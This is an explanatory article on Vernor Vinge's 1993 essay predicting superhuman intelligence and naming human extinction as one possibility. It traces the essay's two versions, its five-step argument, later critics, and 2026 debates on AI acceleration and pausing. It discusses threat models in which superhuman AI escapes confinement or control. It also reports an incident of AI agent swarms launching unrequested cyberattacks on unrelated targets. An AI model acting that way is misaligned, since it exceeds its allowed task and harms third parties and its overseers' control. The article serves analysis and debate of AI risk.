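# Vernor Vinge's 1993 warning that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility"

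## The passage, its author and its two published versions

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is an essay by Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named human extinction as one possibility. He presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium in Ohio that NASA co-sponsored. At the end of that year, the full text appeared in NASA's proceedings and a shortened version appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*.

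San Diego State University lists Vinge (1944–2024) as professor emeritus of computer science for 1972 to 2000. He had been publishing fiction since 1965, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* won a Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, in 1993. The magazine Locus, in its obituary *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credits him with introducing the concept of the technological singularity.

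### The symposium

The meeting, "Vision 21: Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering in the Era of Cyberspace", took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it. In the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers explain that the space programme always concentrates on near-term hardware, and that they wanted to gather people interested in "speculative far-term concepts". The catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), gives the subject as the science and technology that space exploration will need "over the next thousand years".

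Vision-21 was also the name of the volunteer group of scientists and engineers at Lewis who ran the event. Marc Millis, who introduced the group in the proceedings, explained its purpose with an S-shaped curve, in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all as it nears its physical limits. By then, the organisations that have mastered it are badly placed to invent its successor, just as mastery of sails and rigging did not produce the steamship. The group therefore wanted a setting where engineers could air ideas too immature for a formal project review. For its discussions at the centre, it drew up a worksheet on which listeners noted an idea's positive and interesting points before its weak ones.

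The organisers invited four keynote speakers, each of whom had done notable work in two fields. Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had also proposed ways to use tethers in space transport. Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center studied Mars and worked on the remote control of robots. Myron Krueger was a founder of virtual reality who worked on both its art and its science. Vinge was a mathematician, computer scientist and novelist.

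So his essay was an invited talk, and *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list on his university web page, includes it as a "presentation" at the symposium. NASA printed it under his name and university affiliation in a section for featured speakers. The same volume has a proposal to survey and eventually colonise the Milky Way, and the foreword endorses none of the speakers' predictions. NASA provided the platform and printed the essay, but the opinions were Vinge's, and it would be a mistake to describe them as a NASA finding or forecast.

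### The essay, in order

The essay takes up pages 11 to 22 of the proceedings. It has a title page with an abstract, nine pages of argument in four parts, and an annotated list of sources that includes both science-fiction stories and technical papers.

Vinge begins with the claim that humanity is close to a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. The cause would be the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence", and he sees four ways to get there:

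- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- connections between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense therefore includes more than artificial intelligence (AI). An enhanced person would qualify, and so would a network that includes people. The passage on extinction covers all of these, because Vinge asks there about the time after superhuman intelligence of any kind appears.

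The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge bases his date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He expects superhuman intelligence "during the next thirty years", which from 1993 means by 2023. He then mentions the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. To avoid the same vagueness, Vinge gives calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This second statement allows seven more years than the first, and it is more careful because it gives the dates outside which he would count himself wrong. In notes written in 2003 and printed with a later reprint, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, still called the range "reasonable".

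Vinge then argues that the event would be more than just another invention, because progress would speed up once an intelligence greater than ours drove it. That progress might include creating still more intelligent entities at ever shorter intervals. He compares the step to the one from animals to humans. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would run such trials much faster still.

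Vinge calls the event the Singularity and defines it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". For an earlier use of the word, he quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge reads von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and says that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches".

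Vinge takes the idea of the runaway from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could in turn design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vinge thinks that Good captured the essence of the process but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge writes, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

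Vinge calls the time after the Singularity the Post-Human era. He never formally defines the term, but it clearly enough means the time when humans no longer direct events. The abstract says "the human era will be ended", and he describes the change as a runaway beyond any hope of control. He suggests the era might begin within a month or two of the Singularity, or within a day or two. He admits that he would be more comfortable looking at all this from a thousand years away than from twenty.

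In the second part of the essay, Vinge asks whether people can avoid the Singularity. He first concedes that it may never come, for instance if brains turn out to have far more computing power than most researchers assumed. He then argues that if it can come it will, because competition rewards every advance in automation, and that nobody could keep a superhuman intelligence safely locked up. The passage on extinction comes right after these arguments, on page 16, about halfway through the nine-page essay.

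In the next part of the paper, Vinge proposes Intelligence Amplification, his name for reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people with computers and networks. His suggestions range from chess tournaments for teams of people and machines to direct links between nerves and silicon. He had hoped to find clearly safer routes this way but says he did not. In the last part, he imagines the best outcome he can think of, with humans as their own successors and something close to immortality, and finds even this strange and in places frightening. His closing lines are still hopeful, as he thinks much of what people value "need never be lost".

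### The passage

Vinge opens by asking how bad the Post-Human era could be if the Singularity "can not be prevented or confined". He has little doubt about this condition, since he has just argued that neither prevention nor confinement would work, but his warning still depends on those two arguments. The question does not yet arise for someone who thinks that governments could hold the technology back or that engineers could contain it. The warning also depends on the Singularity being possible at all, which Vinge had left open two pages earlier.

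Vinge's reply is "Well ... pretty bad," followed by "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility." He does not give a probability or describe how extinction would happen, how long it would take, or whether the superhuman intelligence would intend it. He presents extinction as one of several possibilities, and the rest of the paragraph is about the others. The word "physical" leaves room for futures in which human bodies are gone but minds somewhat like human ones continue, which Vinge turns to a few lines later.

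Vinge first adds a remark in brackets, which he credits to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. The remark is that, given everything such technology could do, governments might simply decide they no longer need citizens. It is easy to miss that Drexler was speaking of nanotechnology and that the danger comes from governments, with no superhuman machine involved. Vinge paraphrases Drexler and gives no page number, although his sources include Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

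Vinge's next sentence reads, "Yet physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility." A quotation that omits it leaves the impression that extinction was the worst outcome he could imagine, when he wrote that it might not be.

Vinge instead offers an analogy to the different ways humans treat animals. "Some of the crude physical abuses are implausible, yet...." he writes, leaving the sentence unfinished. He then supposes that the Post-Human world would still have uses for artificial minds of roughly human ability, which he calls human equivalents. They might run inside autonomous devices or handle the lower functions of a larger mind. Some might only process signals, and these "would be more like whales than humans". Others might closely resemble people but have a single-mindedness that would put them in a mental hospital today. None of them need be flesh and blood, but they might be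 the closest thing left to a human being.

The paragraph ends with advice that Vinge attributes to Good, the "Meta-Golden Rule": "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge calls the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and reports that most of his friends do not believe in it because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. He could not find where Good had written it. In his list of sources, he asks for help and gives only his recollection of hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s.

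### The magazine version

The shorter text began with a request from Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who was guest editor of the Summer 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review (1993). In an introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), Brand recalls asking Vinge for something on the subject, and Vinge replying that he had just presented a paper on it. Vinge revised the paper and sent it in, and the magazine ran it in the Winter issue. He describes the result as "slightly changed", which is fair for the argument as a whole, but a comparison with the 2013 reprint shows larger differences in the passage on extinction.

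| Element of the passage | NASA version | Magazine version | 2013 reprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on extinction | present | identical | identical |
| Drexler's remark on governments and citizens | present | present | present |
| Extinction "may not be the scariest possibility" | present | identical | identical |
| Hint at physical abuse of animals | present | absent | absent |
| Comparison with whales | present | absent | absent |
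| Good's Meta-Golden Rule | present | absent | present, in an added note |
| Name of the era | Post-Human | Posthuman | Posthuman |

The magazine version keeps the suggestion that something might be worse than extinction, along with the analogy with animals. But it leaves out the half-finished sentence about abuse, so the analogy is vaguer. It also drops Good's rule, and with it the question of how a superior mind ought to behave towards an inferior one.

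Only some of the magazine version's other cuts soften the essay. It has no abstract, so it lacks the flat statement that the human era will end. It also omits Drexler's agreement that superhuman intelligences "pose a threat to the human status quo". But it also drops a cheerful digression in which Vinge imagines a universe of benevolent gods and wishes to become one of them. Most of these cuts look like ordinary shortening.

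Copies of both versions circulate online and are easy to confuse. Carnegie Mellon University hosts the magazine version of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), but the header describes the symposium first and the magazine second, which could suggest that the symposium text follows. The copy has the numbered sections and the spelling "Posthuman", lacks the abstract, the whales and Good's rule, and matches the text that Brand introduced. The proceedings are the authority for the NASA wording, but the copy that Vinge kept on his university page is easier to read than NASA's scan.

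The contents list of Whole Earth Review for Winter 1993 gives the article's title as "Technological Singularity" and has it starting on page 88, with the next article on page 96. One bibliographic entry for Vinge's *The coming technological Singularity* (1993) cites the magazine, no. 81, pages 88–95, but uses the title of the NASA version and an abstract in that version's wording. The magazine version does not include the whales or the Meta-Golden Rule.

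## The argument that leads to the warning

Vinge's argument has five steps, though he did not number them. A reader who rejects any of the first four has less reason to fear the fifth.

### 1. Superhuman intelligence is possible and near

Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, citing *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by his fellow speaker Hans Moravec. If the trend continued, machines would at some point match the raw computing power of a human brain. Vinge expected self-aware machines to arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain, because the software would need many false starts. He thought it would be a short step from there to machines more intelligent than people.

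Nobody knew how much computing power a brain has. Vinge reports on a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist outside a biological brain, but they disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were at most a thousand times less powerful than the brain. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A few others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the brain might be ten billion times more powerful than those computers.

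These estimates lead to very different dates. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes after ten doublings, around 2012. A ten-billionfold gap takes 33 doublings and closes around 2058, long after Vinge's outer limit of 2030. If the gap was that large, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

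He also mentions two arguments that would apply no matter how good the hardware became. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program only manipulates symbols, and so understands nothing however well it answers. Vinge concedes that if either is right, the Singularity might never come. He concedes too much to Searle, because a machine that understands nothing in Searle's sense might still design better machines than people can, which is all the rest of Vinge's argument needs. Penrose's objection is more serious for Vinge, because it implies that people can do some intellectual work that computers never will.

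In the symposium's panel discussion, which NASA printed in the proceedings, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, raised another objection by asking how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that it could not, if designing a thing means understanding it as well as one understands a cabinet or a television. But he thought the largest software projects were already moving towards a looser kind of design, in which people let existing tools generate possible solutions and then judge the results. This is a good answer to Landis, but it means the builders would not fully understand what they had built.

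In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) returned to the ways his forecast could fail. One plausible cause, he said, is that people never work out how to write the software. He imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ever larger software projects collapse, demand for better chips disappears, and hardware stagnates even though no physical limit stands in the way. By 2040 in this scenario, ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity went. Vinge still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future.

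By March 2023, thirty years after the symposium, no superhuman intelligence existed. As of December 2026, the wider range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left and looks far more plausible than it did in 2007. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI is now surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain" (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But large gaps remain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, distinguish tasks whose success is easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, from open-ended tasks, where they see it falling further behind. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This result matters for Vinge's forecast because the next step of his argument depends on machines that can do this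 kind of research.

### 2. Progress then runs away

Vinge argues that once a superhuman intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. He distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human one. In Vinge's example it runs a million times faster, so it would live through a subjective year in about 32 seconds. Vinge guessed that such a mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought. Moravec, at the same symposium, imagined a subjective year passing in a single second, about 32 times faster again.

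Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind than a human one. Vinge illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would gain any human insight. He finds it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but thinks it is the better guide to the world after the Singularity. He complains that most speculation considers only speed.

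He expected the change to come quickly and with little warning. It might surprise even the researchers responsible, because they would have only adjusted a few settings on a model whose predecessors had done nothing remarkable.

Robin Hanson, an economist who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, doubted that the improvements would keep getting quicker. People who expect a runaway, he wrote, often picture an engineer who makes itself 1 per cent smarter again and again, and they assume that the task always stays equally hard. Simple arithmetic shows why this assumption matters. Suppose that the first improvement takes a month and makes the engineer work 1 per cent faster. If the task stays equally hard, each improvement takes slightly less time than the one before. The total time never exceeds 101 months, however many improvements there are, so the engineer's intelligence would grow without limit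 in under eight and a half years. But if each improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the last, each takes a full month, and growth continues at a steady 1 per cent a month with no runaway. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down.

Hanson thought that improvements do get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers' productivity improves more and more slowly with practice. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades, but chips had not improved any faster, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder. He added that a faster mind raises what an economy can produce once, but does not by itself make the economy grow faster afterwards.

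Max More, a philosopher who commented on the same occasion, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that very fast minds would soon follow human-level ones, but he thought that waiting for experiments, raising money and working with slower people and organisations would hold them back. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a day-long experiment would seem to take about 2,700 years. More also doubted that strong superhumanity would follow easily from speed. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it.

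Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument about the AI of 2026. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. They do not treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing.

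The evidence from 2026 is less favourable to Hanson than the evidence he had in 1998. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. If so, better tools are now speeding up the development of better tools, which Hanson had not seen happen with computer-aided engineering. Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see his company's technology, but he presents the acceleration as a reason to slow down.

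People still take part in the process, however. Amodei's November essay defines full recursive self-improvement as AI models building their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future. So far the acceleration has taken place over months, which is closer to More's surge than to Vinge's change within a day or two.

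More's objection is also less reassuring than it seems. Slow clinical trials delay the benefits of AI, but AI research happens largely on computers and involves less waiting for patients, regulators and construction. Runaway improvement in AI could therefore go far before the rest of the economy changed much.

### 3. Competition makes prevention impossible

Vinge claims that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances only ensures that somebody else gets them first.

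Anthropic tested a small part of this claim in November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. No accident or law forced the company to do any of this, so a leading competitor can choose to give up some time, which a very strict reading of Vinge would rule out.

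But Amodei's reasons for going no further are much like those in Vinge's essay. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph on the delay, which describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months.

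The delay also changes very little, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Writing for the group, Lifland gives a median estimate that the delay will make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, and thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the company's research continues while the training run waits. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

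Amodei also proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. On generous assumptions, this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but even a delay several times longer than estimated would not overturn Vinge's conclusion. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

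Lifland's group still wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the two countries would probably have to act together. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China.

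This proposal exposes a gap in Vinge's argument. He argues that a ban must fail because someone outside it will go ahead. That is a good argument against a ban by a single country or company, but it is much weaker in the case he describes, where every government is afraid and so has a reason to make a ban that covers everyone. Vinge does not explain why governments would fail to do this. They might be unable to check on each other, and Amodei, who also wants governments to coordinate, names verification as a serious difficulty. They might also miss a private group working in secret. These practical obstacles could prove too great, but they do not make prevention impossible in principle. What happened in 2026 supports the narrower claim that no company is likely to prevent superhuman intelligence by holding back alone.

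### 4. Nobody can safely confine such a mind or bind it with rules

Vinge believed that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules would make a superhuman intelligence safe. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had argued that such precautions would let people examine and use its results safely.

Vinge's case here again rests partly on competition. He thinks rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so people would come to prefer the more dangerous kind. An international agreement that removed the pressure to compete would weaken this step as well as the one before it. In 1965, I. J. Good had left open whether people could control such a machine. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".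 Vinge quotes this condition but does not expect anyone to meet it.

The disagreement continues. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland doubts that within a year or two researchers will know, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI.

### 5. Extinction may therefore follow

If superhuman intelligence is coming, improves itself rapidly and can be neither prevented nor controlled, people will no longer decide what happens to them. Vinge names extinction as one possible result. He gives no probability or mechanism, and his only support is a comparison with animals. His remark about rabbits and tools answers the assumption that the makers of an ultraintelligent machine would stay in charge of it. The comparison is effective against that assumption because rabbits are less intelligent than humans and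 do not control them.

The comparison with rabbits is a much weaker guide to what the more intelligent party would do. Humans have wiped out some species, and they farm, protect or ignore others, so the comparison makes extinction believable without making it likely. It also leaves out an important difference. Rabbits did not create humans or influence what humans want, but people will either build the superhuman intelligence or become it.

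The philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting in 1998 alongside Hanson and More, started from this difference. He argued that a superintelligence would have the values of its creators unless they made a serious mistake, and that great intelligence would not by itself lead it to revolt and choose a worthier goal. In principle it could have any goal. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He could not imagine why anyone would build such a machine on purpose, but allowed that a superintelligence might acquire unintended values.

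Bostrom did not mention extinction in this part of his comment, but his example helps explain how a machine might come to destroy people, which Vinge's passage does not. A machine whose only goal was to make park benches could destroy people without hating them, because their bodies and their planet are matter it could use. The danger would come from a mistake in the machine's goals combined with the power to carry them out. This claim is more definite than Vinge's and in one way more hopeful, since people can try to avoid a mistake.

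At the symposium, Vinge had hinted that a company might give its machines exactly the drive it intended and everyone else might still suffer. Myron Krueger, the virtual-reality pioneer, suggested during the panel that intelligent computers would cooperate with each other unless people programmed them to compete. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably be those whose creators "had a motive for making them competitive".

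The AI of 2026 offers a limited test of Bostrom's point. In his September essay, Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he reports similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. Such unintended behaviour is a long way from human extinction, but it has turned out to be fairly common in systems much weaker than those Vinge and Bostrom were discussing.

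Vinge did not forecast extinction. In his 2007 talk he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future", which suggests that he did not expect it to kill everyone.

Shortly after the passage on extinction, Vinge repeats that people cannot prevent the Singularity, but adds, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He says that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and that people are free to set the initial conditions so that events turn out less harmful. Amodei holds a stronger version of this view. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

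Vinge can consistently say that people cannot stop an event but can influence how it happens. But his premises make that influence hard to use. Careful preparation takes time and money, and if competition is strong enough to make every ban fail, anyone who stops to prepare will be at a disadvantage. Vinge also defines the Singularity as the point where existing models stop working. Bostrom objected in 1998 that people who really believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good Singularity, because they could not tell what their actions would lead to. Vinge partly admits the difficulty, writing that, as with starting an avalanche, it may not be clear "what the right guiding nudge really is".

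## The outcomes Vinge distinguished: extinction, unneeded citizens and minds used as components

Vinge named three different things that could go wrong after the Singularity. The first is physical extinction, which would leave no human bodies. The second, from Drexler's remark, is that a government might have reason to stop caring whether its people live. The third, which Vinge thought might be scarier than extinction, concerns how minds of human quality would live in a world they do not run. All three could happen in the same future, since a government might get rid of its citizens and keep artificial minds modelled on them at work.

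### Physical extinction

Physical extinction means that no living human body remains, though Vinge does not define the phrase. The word "physical" matters because he thought minds might outlast bodies. In the best future he could imagine, he hoped "that humans themselves would become their own successors".

Suppose that in a thousand years there are no biological humans, but many minds descended from them. In one history, people chose over several generations to move their minds into computers, and the last of those who refused died of old age, well cared for. In another, a machine killed everyone and kept copies of a few scanned brains because they were useful. The human race is physically extinct in both. Almost anyone would call the second a catastrophe, but many people would hesitate to say the same of the first. To judge such a future, one also has to know whether people agreed to the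 change, whether the new minds continue the old ones, and what their lives are like.

Vinge was probably thinking of something closer to the second history, or of a world with no human successors at all, since he was explaining how bad things could get. His best case does not require physical extinction. He expects some people to remain unaltered and wants those who change to treat them kindly, perhaps by letting them seem to be "masters of godlike slaves".

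### Governments that no longer need citizens

The closest match for Drexler's remark in *Engines of Creation* (1986) is in the chapter "Engines of Destruction". Drexler argues there that nanotechnology and advanced AI would together produce intelligent robots, and that a state with such robots could prosper after discarding some of its people or, in principle, all of them. A democracy would mainly stop needing people as officials and taxpayers, and Drexler thought some of the results might be welcome. But totalitarian states have depended on human labour for their power, and mass murder has been expensive and hard to organise. Advanced technology would remove both obstacles, so Drexler feared that such states might kill their people wholesale.

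Vinge's one-sentence paraphrase of Drexler keeps the central idea but loses much of the detail. It mentions only nanotechnology, although Drexler's argument also needs AI to run the robots. It drops his distinction between democracies and totalitarian states, so it seems to apply to every government. Vinge also writes only that governments would no longer "need" citizens, which could mean neglect or the loss of political rights as well as killing.

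All of this could happen without any machine being hostile. A government normally depends on its people for taxes, work, soldiers and officials, and people can refuse to provide them. That gives even those without a vote some power over their rulers. If machines do the work, fight the wars and produce the wealth, rulers can ignore a refusal and no longer have to treat people well, though they still might.

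*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this mechanism at length. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people's votes and consumer choices lose influence, and institutions lose their practical reasons to look after people. These losses reinforce each other, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. Eventually people may be unable to win back control, even if no AI system ever tried to seize it.

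Drexler imagined a government that decides to discard its people, but in this newer account that can happen without anyone deciding it, and officials may lose control along with everyone else. Drexler also assumed that a democracy would go on serving its people after it stopped needing their labour, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes may protect people less once they have nothing else to bargain with. Their paper cites neither Vinge nor Drexler, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

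Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, as if a society would move towards catastrophe without noticing or organising against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

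This is a good objection to the claim that people are bound to lose control. But strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work because a state needs the people who take part, so they would become less effective as machines took over those people's jobs. Resistance would therefore have to come early. Jedlička thinks it may, because the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

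### Human equivalents inside larger minds

Vinge thought one outcome might be worse than extinction, and he introduces it by asking readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. People keep some as pets, eat some, put some to work, experiment on some and ignore the rest. How an animal lives depends largely on what people want from it. Vinge admits that some of the cruder physical abuses are implausible in a Post-Human world, but a superhuman intelligence could still have work for lesser minds to do.

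These lesser minds are Vinge's human equivalents, and some of them would be "self-aware daemons in the lower functioning of larger sentients". In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background without a user's attention. Vinge is referring to *The Society of Mind*, in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky describes a mind as a collection of many small processes that aren't intelligent by themselves. Vinge expects a superhuman mind to be built similarly, except that some of its parts would be as capable as a person.

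Vinge's most extreme example is a human equivalent that does nothing but digital signal processing, such as filtering and analysing sound or radio signals. He does not explain why such a mind would be more like a whale than a human, though he may have been thinking of whales' large brains and reliance on sound. The single-minded workers are easier to picture because, apart from their devotion to one job, they would resemble people in most ways.

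Vinge does not say why this might be scarier than extinction. One possible reason is that these minds could suffer for as long as somebody found them useful, unable to escape even by dying. Another is that they might be perfectly content but have frighteningly little of human life left in them. The text fits the second reason better, since Vinge writes of dedication and one-sidedness and never mentions pain. But the comparison with animals and the unfinished sentence about abuse suggest that he also had cruelty in mind.

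### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Under the ordinary golden rule, people should treat others as they would like to be treated. Good's version involves a superior, an inferior, and someone in between who must decide how to treat the inferior. People are in the middle if they have power over animals or simple machines now and expect superhuman minds to have power over them later.

In the text that NASA printed, Vinge says the rule's "game-theoretic payoff" is hard to state. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can explain much of the kindness among equals, because someone who is treated well can return the favour and someone who is cheated can retaliate. A rabbit can't do either to a person. The superhuman mind could reward the person, but it gained nothing from the person's kindness to the rabbit.

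Suppose that a person loses one unit by being kind to an inferior and gains a hundred if a superior is kind to them. Following the rule is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of kind treatment by more than one percentage point. If the superior ignores how people treat rabbits, following the rule does not raise that chance, and the kindness is a pure loss. The rule could be worthwhile if the superior was watching and cared. It might care if it suspected that something still more powerful was watching it, but that is a lot to assume.

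Vinge suggests another reason to take the rule seriously. If people could follow it, he writes, that might bear on "the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". Human kindness would show that at least one kind of powerful mind can be good to weaker ones without getting anything back. People's treatment of animals so far is mixed evidence, and a superhuman mind might be very unlike a human one.

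While searching for Good's source, Vinge did find related work by Andrew Haley and G. Harry Stine on "metalaw", rules for dealing with extraterrestrials. Haley's rule was to treat others as they would want to be treated, which helps when their needs are very different from ours. The rule does not solve Vinge's problem, because it too gives the stronger party no reason to obey.

### Comparison with Bostrom's existential risks

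Nine years after Vinge's talk, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the field a definition and a classification. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The disaster must affect all of humanity, and there must be no recovery from it. Bostrom divides such disasters into four classes:

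- a bang, in which intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly;
- a crunch, in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman;
- a shriek, in which a posthuman world arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable;
- a whimper, in which a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses nearly everything people value.

Bostrom uses "posthuman" to mean a society of greatly enhanced beings that people might one day become. This is close to Vinge's best case, but Vinge's "Post-Human era" covers any world that humans no longer direct. Unlike Vinge in his paragraph, Bostrom therefore counts it as a disaster if humanity stays as it is for ever.

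| Outcome | Class in Bostrom | Does it involve vast suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and leave no successors | Bang, if sudden | Not necessarily |
| Bodies die out, but minds descended from humans flourish | Not a disaster by the definition | No |
| One government kills its citizens | Not existential, but terminal for that population | Terrible, but on a smaller scale |
| A world government lasts for good and no longer needs people | Shriek, or a bang if it leads to sudden extinction | Possibly |
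| Human equivalents serve as parts of larger minds | Shriek or whimper | Yes, if very many of them suffer |

The definition does not quite fit the first outcome, extinction. One of Bostrom's bangs is a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind. For example, it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem it was given. But that machine is also intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it survived, some intelligence from Earth would remain. The example fits the definition only if the machine does not count as intelligent life, or if the loss of humanity's potential is what matters. For the same reason, the definition does not settle whether it matters that the people alive today survive, a question Bostrom raises but leaves open.

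The whimper comes closest to Vinge's single-minded workers. Bostrom points out that digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they might evolve much faster than people. Minds that spent everything on productive work could make more copies of themselves than minds that spent some of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything that does not help them compete. Over time the hobbyists would own a shrinking share of the world's resources, and without very secure property rights they might disappear. The activities that survived might not involve consciousness.

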